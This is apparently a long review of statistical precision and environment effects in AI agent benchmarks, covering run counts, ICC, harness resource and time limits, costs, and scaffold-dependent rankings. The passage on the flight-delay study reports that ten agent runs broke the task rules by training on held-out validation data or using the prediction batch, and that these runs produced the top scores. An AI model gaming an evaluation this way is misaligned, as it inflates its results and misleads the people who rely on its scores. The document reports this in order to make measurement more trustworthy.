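In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 tasks, even with random variation between runs of the same task eliminated. The example uses a D of 1/9 for two models whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. Those assumptions actually give a D of 1/12, which lowers the number of tasks to 727. With a D of 1/12, a gain below 3.6 points can't be reliably detected on 500 tasks, however many times each task is repeated. Two versions of one agent usually differ less from task to task, so the smallest detectable gain is lower for them.

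Published comparisons rarely use close to this many runs. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 171 results from nine papers on methods that automatically improve an agent by proposing changes to its prompts, stored notes or scaffold and keeping those that score higher. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averaged over more than one run of the improvement process.

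The team then repeated the process 1,030 times with seven methods. Each repetition produces a different improved agent, and this variation adds to the noise in testing it. Detecting a 3.4-point lead would take about 5 repetitions per method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Detecting a 1.2-point lead on Terminal-Bench, the lower quartile of the published margins, would take 181. In simulations with one repetition per method, the best of four methods scored highest only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

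### Intraclass correlation and mixed models

Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting how the variance divides between tasks and runs as the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements of a patient agree. In the notation above,

ICC = B/(B + W)

An ICC of 1 means the agent either always succeeds or always fails at any given task. An ICC of 0 means every task has the same success rate and the results differ only by chance. The paper uses the usual medical bands, which rate values below 0.50 as poor and those of 0.75 or more as good.

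Its example is two agents that both score 73%, one with an ICC of 0.66 and the other with 0.30. The first would succeed twice in a row about 66% of the time and the second about 59%, because pass^2 equals p² + ICC × p(1 − p), where p is now the average success rate.

Two OpenAI models with web search made 64 attempts at each of GAIA's 165 questions. Estimates of the intraclass correlation (ICC) from two attempts were too high, because chance differences between the questions' average scores looked like differences in difficulty. The estimates settled after 8 to 16 attempts on the easier questions and about 32 on the hardest.

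An agent can have a higher ICC because its success rates differ more between questions, even if its results on each question are less consistent. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable. But their figures imply that W, the variation between attempts at the same question, was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o failed nearly every attempt, so its results varied little between questions or between attempts. GPT-5's ICC was higher because its success rates differed much more between questions.

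Mustahsan and colleagues trust a gain in accuracy only if ICC also rises, which is too strict. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark of research questions that draw on several documents, GPT-5 scored 77% and GPT-4o with search scored 64%, but GPT-5 had the lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). The lower ICC means users should expect more variation from one attempt to the next, but it does not cast doubt on an average over 64 attempts. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend reporting the variance within tasks, which would prevent such misreadings.

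The US standards agency NIST published a more general method in February 2026 as report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so evaluators need to state which one a score estimates.

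Generalized linear mixed models can estimate generalized accuracy. A simple version sets the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal to the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. Software then estimates the abilities and difficulties together. In tests with 22 language models on three question-and-answer benchmarks, this approach gave about the same scores as simple averaging, with narrower confidence intervals.

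The difficulty estimates can also help identify faulty questions. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the publication, shows how the method separates the two kinds of variance. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on questions about logical fallacies, but their results on any one penguin question were more consistent, and the penguin questions differed more from each other. ICC expresses the same division in one number, but it doesn't estimate the difficulty of each question or tighten the error bars. The mixed model requires extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, which evaluators have to check. NIST's demonstration did not include agents.

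### 584 runs on one machine-learning task

Someone choosing an agent for a particular job has only one task to test, so only more runs can make the comparison more precise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) measured how much repeated runs help in this situation. The agents started with a working program that trains a model to predict whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and they could run up to 40 experiments to improve the program. The program trained the model on flights from 2005, and the agents checked their progress on 100,000 flights from 2006.

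The final score is the model's AUC on a million other flights from 2006 that no agent saw. If every late flight is paired with every punctual one, AUC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the late flight the higher risk of delay. The original program scored 0.7148.

The first of three studies tested six scaffolds with several open-weight models, mostly three times each, for 116 runs. The second combined three scaffolds (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six resulting agents 52 times, for 312 runs. The third tested the same three scaffolds with GLM-5.3, a larger relative of one of those models, for another 156 runs.

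In the second study, the standard deviation between runs of the same agent was 0.0107, while the six agents' averages differed by at most 0.0095. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents with the same model by averaging three runs of each, the worse agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible selections of runs.

The formula 16 s²/Δ² suggests that separating the best and worst scaffolds would take 39 runs of each on GLM-5.3 and 113 on the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash. These pairs have the widest gaps and were picked after the results were in, so closer pairs would need more runs. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher than the smaller one, a difference that would take 21 runs per model to detect. With one run of each, the smaller model still scored higher 28% of the time.

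Yet three attempts were enough to get a better program. Keeping the one that scored best on the 2006 flights the agents could use raised the median final score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the spread between the six agents. Keeping the best of ten raised it by 0.0136. The extra attempts mainly protected against a bad run. With ten attempts, the 5th percentile of the results rose by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

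Picking a program is easier than ranking agents because a finished program can be scored very precisely. Scoring on a million flights adds an error of about 0.0005, a twentieth of the variation between runs. By contrast, the improvement methods that Zeng and colleagues studied pick changes to an agent from one or two noisy attempts per task. In their tests on Terminal-Bench, a single attempt identified the better of two changes 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Over successive rounds, the recorded scores rose by 7 to 9 points, but careful retesting found changes between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

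Best-of-three selection also depends on rejecting programs that break the rules. Ten of the 312 runs produced such programs, including the seven with the highest scores, so choosing by score alone would have picked one of them. Five trained on the labelled 2006 flights meant only for checking progress, and five calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. Without these ten, the best score falls from 0.8293 to 0.7695. No agent had seen the hidden flights, and the extra training data may have made some models better at predicting them.

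Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka then retrained the programs from the second and third studies and tested them on a million flights from 2007. The table leaves out the programs that broke the rules.

| Difference in AUC | 2006 flights | 2007 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over the original program | 0.0280 | 0.0092 |
| Standard deviation between runs of one agent | 0.0107 | 0.0060 |
| Spread of the six agents' averages | 0.0095 | 0.0021 |
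| Gain from keeping the best of three | 0.0081 | 0.0022 |
| Gain from the larger GLM model | 0.0091 | 0.0027 |

Only a third of the gain remained, and 33 of the 446 programs did worse than the original, which none had done on the 2006 flights. Scoring more runs on 2006 data would not have revealed this. It would only have made the estimate for 2006 more precise, and a user in 2007 no longer cared about that year. The study covers one task, so its run counts may not apply to other work, and it did not test why the gains shrank.

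### The cost of repetition and smaller task sets

On the flight task, a run cost between $0.45 and $10.67 at list prices. The 113 runs each of pi and OpenCode on the smaller GLM model would cost about $116, and the 39 runs each of pi and Hermes on the larger one about $750. On a benchmark, these costs are multiplied by the number of tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost roughly $40,000 with only one run per configuration. Testing one agent on the leaderboard's 50 SWE-bench tasks cost a median of $163, or $3.26 per task. At that price, nine runs of each of two agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would cost about $29,000, and 36 runs of each about $117,000.

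Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts. A result is most informative about an agent's ability when the probability p of solving the task is near one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. Tasks that nearly all agents solve or nearly all fail do little to separate them. The filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks and largely preserved the ranking of agents. On Terminal-Bench, the ranking from 39 of the 89 tasks had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the full benchmark, where 1 means the same order.

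Random subsets of that size did as well as the filter on Terminal-Bench. But on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, the filter achieved a correlation of 0.90, while random subsets averaged 0.78 and fell as low as 0.59.

The smaller task sets predict absolute scores much less accurately than rankings, especially for scaffolds not in the earlier data. The method also first needs full results from at least five to ten agents. It does not work on SciCode, where only 4 of 65 tasks fall in the middle band. A sudden jump in agent ability can also make the chosen tasks too easy.

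A high rank correlation is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because most pairs on a leaderboard have scores far enough apart to be easy to order. In one of Ndzomga's harder tests, with scaffolds held out, the best subsets still misordered about one pair in ten, and close competitors are the most likely to be misordered. Most of the full results came from single runs, so the ranking that the subsets reproduce is itself uncertain. Smaller sets are therefore most useful for routine screening, with the savings going into repeated runs of the closest candidates.

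Srinivasan and Menzies tested a more direct way to focus spending on agents that are hard to tell apart. Successive halving gives every agent a small budget, drops the lower-scoring half and divides further spending among the rest. Their target was to choose, in 80% of cases, an affordable agent whose score was not significantly below that of the best affordable one. On the SWE-bench data, successive halving met this target at 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. With 48 tasks, however, an agent can be more than ten points behind without the difference being significant, and the saving shrinks if the tester insists on the best agent or doesn't know the cost of each task in advance. Srinivasan and Menzies also found that using medium-difficulty tasks to estimate the cost of running an agent on the full benchmark can give a figure 20.4% too low, so a buyer who relies on Ndzomga's filter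 should estimate running costs separately.

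## How the test environment changes the score

Extra runs reduce random error, but they can't correct for a condition that is the same in every run. If a server kills any agent that uses more than two gigabytes of memory, the average of a hundred runs precisely measures how the agent does under that limit. Another team with a server that allows more memory may get a different average that is just as precise. Most of these conditions depend on how a tester sets up the evaluation harness.

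### What the harness does in each run

For each run, the harness builds a container, sets limits on it, starts the agent, enforces the limits while the agent works, grades the result and saves the logs. Any of these steps can change the score.

Harbor, an evaluation harness from the creators of Terminal-Bench, keeps each task's settings in a file in that task's folder. The sample file in Harbor's documentation gives the agent 120 seconds, one processor, 2,048 megabytes of memory and internet access.

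Harnesses usually build the container from an image, a stored copy of an operating system and its software, but anything the agent downloads during the run can still change. In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team reported that nine of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 relied on outside resources that had changed since the team built the benchmark. Some environments are also hard to run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. If an agent solves 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%.

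The harness then starts the agent, and may need to install the scaffold first. If the scaffold comes from the ACP registry, a public catalogue, Harbor fetches the newest version unless the tester specifies one. The same command run a month later can therefore test a different version of the scaffold.

When the agent stops, Harbor runs the task's tests, which write a number called the reward to a file. A run that crashes before this leaves no reward, and Harbor counts a missing reward as zero by default. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 60 succeed, 35 fail and 5 crash. The score is 60% if crashes count as failures and 63% if the tester leaves them out. The fairer figure depends on what caused the crashes, since an agent can crash its own container by using too much memory.

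Harnesses and testers vary in how they treat such errors. Epoch AI normally makes sure no errors remain before it publishes a score. Inspect, a harness maintained by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets testers choose how many runs may end in an error before the whole evaluation fails. AISI's *Handling Errors* gives a limit of 10% of runs as an example.

Testers need the logs to tell a crash from a wrong answer, but the logs can be misleading. Model providers limit how many requests a customer may send per minute. Kapoor and colleagues found that some agents neither retried nor reported requests refused under these limits, so the harness graded those runs as wrong answers.

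### Anthropic's experiment with resource limits

The software that runs containers has two memory settings, the amount it reserves for a container and the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, shows how much these settings can affect scores.

When Anthropic's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on the company's own cluster, their scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, and the engineers had set that amount as both the guaranteed minimum and the hard limit, so a momentary spike in memory use could kill a container. The leaderboard's maintainers used a cloud provider that let containers exceed their allocation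 temporarily.

The engineers then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no limit. The table shows the three settings for which Anthropic gives the main figures.

| Ceiling on resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount | 5.8% | |
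| Three times that amount | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (not significant) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. The error rate fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the score barely moved, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. In these runs, the agent had run out of memory while exploring and was not close to a solution.

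Removing the ceiling altogether made the tasks easier. Errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, those runs would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must have come from agents that could now use approaches that need more memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy test suites.

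In one of the benchmark's tasks, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models first install the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which takes much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours agents that can work with few resources, while a loose one favours agents that make good use of plentiful resources. Both abilities are reasonable to measure, but scores obtained under a tight limit are not comparable with scores obtained under a loose one.

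The boundary at three times the recommended amount is uncertain. The difference in score between that setting and the strictest one had a p-value of 0.40, so the experiment neither detected an effect nor ruled one out. The threefold figure applies only to Terminal-Bench 2.0. For other benchmarks, Anthropic recommends that developers specify a reserve and a higher ceiling for each task, set so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. The Terminal-Bench team later used this method to set the resources for version 4.0. Other Claude models showed the same trend with effects of different sizes, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

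A second experiment used 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten runs of each. Scores rose steadily as the engineers added memory, and were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources. The difference may be partly chance, since its standard error would be about one point if the runs varied as much as is typical on SWE-bench Verified.

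Anthropic advises readers to distrust leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points until the testers have documented and matched their settings. Moderate differences in resources changed the Terminal-Bench score by just under 2 points, and Anthropic puts ordinary sampling error at another 1 to 2 points. For an agent that solves half its attempts, getting the sampling error down to ±2 points takes about 2,400 attempts, or 27 runs of each of the 89 tasks. If each agent is run only once, one must lead by at least six tasks, or 6.7 points, for the difference to be statistically significant. The 3-point threshold is therefore lenient for most published comparisons.

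Epoch AI thinks the environment matters less than the scaffold and usually has little effect, unless it is broken or lets agents cheat. Anthropic's results partly support this, since moderate changes in resources had a small effect. But a tester may not realise an environment is broken. In Anthropic's strictest setting, 5.8% of runs ended in infrastructure errors even though the setting followed the benchmark's recommendations exactly.

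### Time limits

Time limits also affect how hard a task is. In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted a result that appeared to put its agent OB-1 at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had replaced the benchmark's time limits, which are five minutes for most tasks, with a flat 30 minutes per task. This gave the agent more time on 75 of the 80 tasks and less on three.

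The maintainers took the score down, though they believed OpenBlock Labs had acted in good faith. The company resubmitted with the correct limits, and OB-1 came first again. The extra time had not decided its rank, but nobody could have known this from the original score.

Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates also varied with the time of day, probably because traffic slowed the model's servers, but they did not measure the effect. They suggest running public benchmarks at several times and on several days to average out the variation.

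Inspect can limit an agent's working time instead of its total time. Working time excludes time spent waiting for a connection or retrying a refused request, as AISI's *Setting Limits* explains. Inspect can't always detect what is happening inside a container, so it may undercount working time, and AISI advises testers to set an ordinary time limit as well. Working time still includes the seconds a slow server takes to write a successful answer, which testers can avoid by limiting tokens or model calls instead. When an agent reaches any of these limits, Inspect still grades its unfinished work, nearly always as incorrect. Terminal-Bench 4.0 simply gives every task eight hours, so the strongest models rarely run out of time.

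### Directory names, operating systems and other unnoticed settings

Resource limits affect what an agent can do, and other parts of the environment influence its choices by becoming part of the text the model reads. For example, coding scaffolds typically give the model the names of its operating system and working directory, and error messages often include the full path to a file.

Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026), by Waldek Mastykarz, describes a test that its environment spoiled. Microsoft wanted to know which cloud provider agents would choose if the instruction didn't name one. The test ran under a user account called "azureuser", so the name of Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure, appeared in every file path and error message. The agent chose Azure, and the team couldn't tell whether it would have done so without seeing the name.

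Agents working in directories with names such as "demo", "test" or "poc" (for "proof of concept") tended to treat the program as disposable. They skipped user authentication, simplified error handling and hard-coded values. A tester might wrongly conclude that the agent never adds authentication unless asked.

Microsoft also gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. Several chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. The agent's command language also depends on the operating system, and is usually bash on Linux and PowerShell on Windows. Models are trained on far more bash than PowerShell, and Mastykarz reports that they recover from errors more reliably in bash.

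Developers' computers usually run a language server, a program that checks code as someone writes it. Agents that receive its reports can correct mistakes before building the program. A bare test container may have no language server, so the same agent misses errors it would have caught on a developer's machine and may build later work on them. Automatic updates can also change the scaffold's prompt between two tests without anyone noticing.

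Mastykarz doesn't report success rates or the number of runs, so these examples show that such details can influence an agent, but not how often they change a score. Repeating the Azure test under a neutral user name would have been a simple check. Mastykarz also expects a specific instruction to outweigh a hint in a path in most cases, so benchmarks with precise instructions and automatic tests are probably less affected by these details than open-ended tests of what an agent prefers.

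Microsoft recommends neutral paths such as "/workspace/project" and containers with fixed versions of every tool. But removing differences between machines narrows what the result applies to. If half of a company's developers use Windows, a well-controlled test on Linux is a poor guide to how the agent will work for them.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Teams that write their own harnesses each choose these settings for themselves. Kapoor and colleagues built a shared harness for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard partly for this reason and partly because running evaluations was slow. Setting up one benchmark could take one person a week, and running its tasks one after another could take several more weeks.

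The harness separates the agent from the benchmark. The agent's developer supplies one function that takes a task and returns an answer, and the benchmark supplies the tasks, files and scoring rules. The harness can create a separate container or virtual machine for each task, which it deletes afterwards. It also enforces the time limits and records every model call and its cost. It can use hundreds of machines at once, which shortens an evaluation from weeks to hours.

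The team used the costs of its first 21,730 runs to work out which models gave the best accuracy for their price on each of the nine benchmarks. The most expensive model was among them on only one benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% and GPT-5 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

The team also compared models at lower and higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it answers. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning did not improve accuracy. Most configurations had only one run, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. If reasoning effort made no difference, 15 improvements out of 36 could easily happen by chance. The comparisons show that extra reasoning doesn't reliably help on these benchmarks, but not that it does harm.

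Kapoor and colleagues measured how often the environment obstructed agents by having a language model read 1,634 logs and flag obstacles such as crashed browsers, missing files and software that would not install.

| Benchmark | Failed runs with an obstacle | Successful runs with an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44% | 28% |
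| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 40% | 11% |

These figures don't mean that the environment caused half of all failures. On AssistantBench, the model flagged only runs that ended without a final answer. Such runs could hardly succeed, so the definition produces much of the gap. People checked samples of the model's judgements, but the reported checks cover other categories. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that an agent might have made a different mistake without the obstacle. Even so, obstacles were common enough that a low score on these benchmarks may partly reflect the test setup.

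### Who uses Harbor and Inspect

Harbor provides a standard format for tasks, ready-made connections to popular scaffolds such as Claude Code, and links to about a dozen cloud services that run containers. Its registry stores numbered versions of benchmarks, so testers can say exactly which version they used.

Anyone who converts a benchmark to Harbor's format has to run the same agents on the original and the converted version, and the two ranges of scores must overlap. This catches large conversion errors but can easily miss small ones. With three runs of each version and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ranges would overlap about 60% of the time even if the conversion had changed the true score by 2 points.

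Terminal-Bench now runs in Harbor, and the benchmark's instructions give a single command that runs every task five times. The software company Quesma also moved CompileBench, its test of whether agents can compile open-source programs, to Harbor. Quesma's *Migrating CompileBench to Harbor* explains that the earlier harness, a mixture of scripts in four languages, had become a burden to maintain.

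AISI released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024. By mid-2026, a companion collection offered more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and over 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code. According to AISI, the safety organisation Apollo Research gave up its internal framework after a three-month trial and now builds all new evaluations on Inspect. METR, which evaluates frontier models, has built a cloud platform on Inspect, and other governments' institutions also use Inspect.

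This is good evidence that serious evaluators rely on shared harnesses, but much of it comes from the organisations that develop those harnesses. It also doesn't show what proportion of published agent scores come from shared harnesses.

### What shared harnesses leave uncontrolled

Two teams can use the same harness and still test agents under different conditions. According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, a task's memory figure can be applied as a limit, as a reserved amount, as both, or not at all. If the tester doesn't choose, Harbor uses the cloud provider's default, so changing providers can change how strictly memory is limited. Testers can also override the figure when they start a run.

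The task file has only one figure for memory, whereas Anthropic recommends two, a reserved amount and a ceiling. Anthropic still followed its own advice when it ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Harbor. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, an online summary of its test settings, each container had the recommended resources reserved for it and a ceiling three times as high.

Tasks in Harbor's format also run in other tools, which don't always apply the same rules. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* describes software that runs Harbor tasks inside Inspect but ignores each task's time limit for the agent. The AI company Prime Intellect lets users multiply a task's time and resources, and its software can't yet cut off internet access for tasks that forbid it. Evaluation tools can also interfere with each other. AISBench's *Harbor Terminal-Bench* warns that installing Harbor alongside AISBench upgrades a shared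 software library, and users must undo the upgrade before testing on other datasets.

None of these harnesses controls what happens on a model provider's servers. Kapoor and colleagues found that the hosting company Together AI had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name, so evaluations before and after the switch tested different models. By default, OpenRouter could send one request to a version of a model that stored its numbers in 4 bits and the next to an 8-bit version.

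A tester's settings can also fail to reach the provider. When Epoch AI tested the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B, one provider did not receive the reasoning setting that OpenRouter was supposed to pass on, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The format of the requests can matter too. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support, almost four times the largest effect in Anthropic's experiment.

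## Whether model rankings survive a change of scaffold

Two testers who match every setting of the environment can still disagree about which model is better if they use different scaffolds. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three scaffolds on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored ten points higher than HY4-Preview in the scaffold OpenCode, but ten points lower in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The two models tied in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

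DeepSeek's advantage in OpenCode may vanish in another scaffold. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of the model depends on the scaffold. A company that already uses OpenCode should still count the advantage in full, because it is choosing a complete agent to deploy. A researcher asking which model is better in general should give it less weight, since the interaction is a source of error in that comparison.

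### Splitting the variance

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies generalizability theory to agents. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in 1972 for measurements of human behaviour. The paper uses a larger version of the mixed model that NIST recommends. Besides the AI model's ability and the task's difficulty, this version has a term for the scaffold's quality and three for interactions: how well the model suits the task, how well the scaffold suits the task, and how well the model suits the scaffold. The paper then estimates how much each term varies.

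When all the models attempt the same tasks in the same scaffolds, an easy task or a good scaffold raises every score together and leaves the ranking alone. Four variances still matter:

- V_M, the variance between the models' general abilities
- V_MS, the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds
- V_MT, the variance from how well particular models suit particular tasks
- V_R, the remaining variance, including chance differences between runs

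With N tasks and S scaffolds, the ranking reliability is

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MS/S + V_MT/N + V_R/(S·N))

R ranges from 0, when the differences between scores are all error, to 1, when they contain no error. It is also the expected correlation between the models' scores on two such tests with different tasks and scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the last two terms, so R cannot exceed V_M / (V_M + V_MS/S).

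Suppose V_M and V_MS are equal. With one scaffold, the reliability R cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, however many tasks the tester adds. With four scaffolds, the maximum is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8. Suppose also that V_MT equals V_M and V_R is 3.3 times V_M. Running 200 tasks in one scaffold then gives a reliability of 0.49, while running 50 tasks in each of four scaffolds gives 0.78 with the same number of runs.

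If abilities and errors are normally distributed, two tests with a reliability of 0.5 would rank a random pair of models in the same order about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a reliability of 0.8, the figure would be about 80%.

When complete agents are ranked, the scaffold's quality and its fit with the model count as real differences between agents. Only variation tied to particular tasks and runs counts as error, and adding tasks can make that error arbitrarily small. If the two scaffold variances missing from the formula also equal V_M, ranking complete agents on 50 tasks has a reliability of 0.97. Reliability is 0.48 when the same tasks are used to rank models in one scaffold.

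### Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks, but 97% came from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The other thirteen, from the *Harbor-Index* collection, each had too few tasks for a separate estimate. The leaderboard data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model. The table gives the reliability of three rankings, which are of complete agents, of models, and of models if the number of tasks were unlimited.

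| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Complete agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
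| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The benchmarks rank complete agents very reliably, but most of them rank models poorly. Adding unlimited tasks would help most on τ-bench Airline, where it would raise the reliability of model rankings by only 0.10. Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, already has 300 tasks, and adding more would improve reliability very little.

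Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings from two scaffolds would agree on the same tasks. This inter-scaffold reliability ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, nearly the same as the model figures in the table. The two measures match this closely only when S is 1, so the model figures evidently describe rankings from a single scaffold, and using more scaffolds would raise them. On Online-Mind2Web, the formula gives a ceiling of about 0.42 with four scaffolds, and raising it to 0.75 would take seventeen.

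These estimates are very uncertain because the data are sparse. No benchmark has more than three scaffolds, and eleven of the thirteen scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577. USACO has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 model-scaffold pairings, so just one model ran with both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models did. One or two models give little evidence of how the rest would perform with a new scaffold, so the figures for these benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

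The scaffolds are not a random sample either. Most benchmarks pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark, and these probably differ more than two commercial coding tools do. Reliability also depends on which models are ranked. If they are about equally good, V_M is small, and even an excellent benchmark will rank them unreliably.

### Spreading tasks over several benchmarks

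To get more from the sparse data, Hardy and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all nine benchmarks. This analysis compares AI models across many kinds of work, so a model's unusual strength on one benchmark also counts as error. They project that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise ranking reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

The estimated variance is 0.61 between models, 0.27 for the fit between model and benchmark, 0.13 for the fit between model and scaffold, and 0.30 for combinations of all three. With unlimited tasks and one scaffold, the ceiling for a single benchmark is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or 0.47. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises the ceiling to 0.76. Only adding scaffolds reduces the 0.13, and a second one would raise the ceiling to about 0.84.

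Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark is projected to give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, while the full set costs more than $47,000. Pooling the benchmarks doesn't help someone who only wants to know which model is better at one skill, such as programming.

Hardy and colleagues checked their estimates of model ability against rankings from four other agent benchmarks. Their estimates matched those rankings better than simple average scores did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. But three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models, and none of the four differences was statistically significant on its own.

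### Controlled comparisons of scaffolds

Liu and Han ran every model in every scaffold and repeated many of the runs to see how much scores changed by chance. Leaderboards, by contrast, include only the pairings of model and scaffold that people happen to test. The table shows the percentage of the 45 hard tasks solved, averaged over one to three runs.

| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
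|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81 | 82 | 84 |
| HY4-Preview | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52 | 46 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49 | 49 | 42 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 42 | 40 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44 | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23 | 31 | 24 |

Six of the seven models keep the same order in all three scaffolds, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash moves between second and fourth place. Liu and Han also tested four of the models on the 447 remaining tasks that ran in their setup, and those four again kept their order in every scaffold.

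Applying the reliability formula to the table, and treating all unexplained variation as error, gives about 0.94 for a single scaffold. Claude Opus 5.5 inflates this figure because it is so far ahead of the other models, but the result is still 0.80 without it. Both values are well above the 0.54 that Hardy and colleagues estimated for their smaller SWE-bench set. Their calculation used different models, scaffolds and scales, so the results needn't agree exactly. But for these coding tasks, the controlled data deserve more weight because all seven models ran in all three scaffolds.

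Averaged over the seven models, the scaffolds differed by at most 1.5 points, and none led consistently. In the median case, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of the hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Liu and Han found two larger effects in particular pairings of model and scaffold. On the larger task set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The lower score was associated with replies that hit the output limit, which OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and the lead held over two runs in each scaffold.

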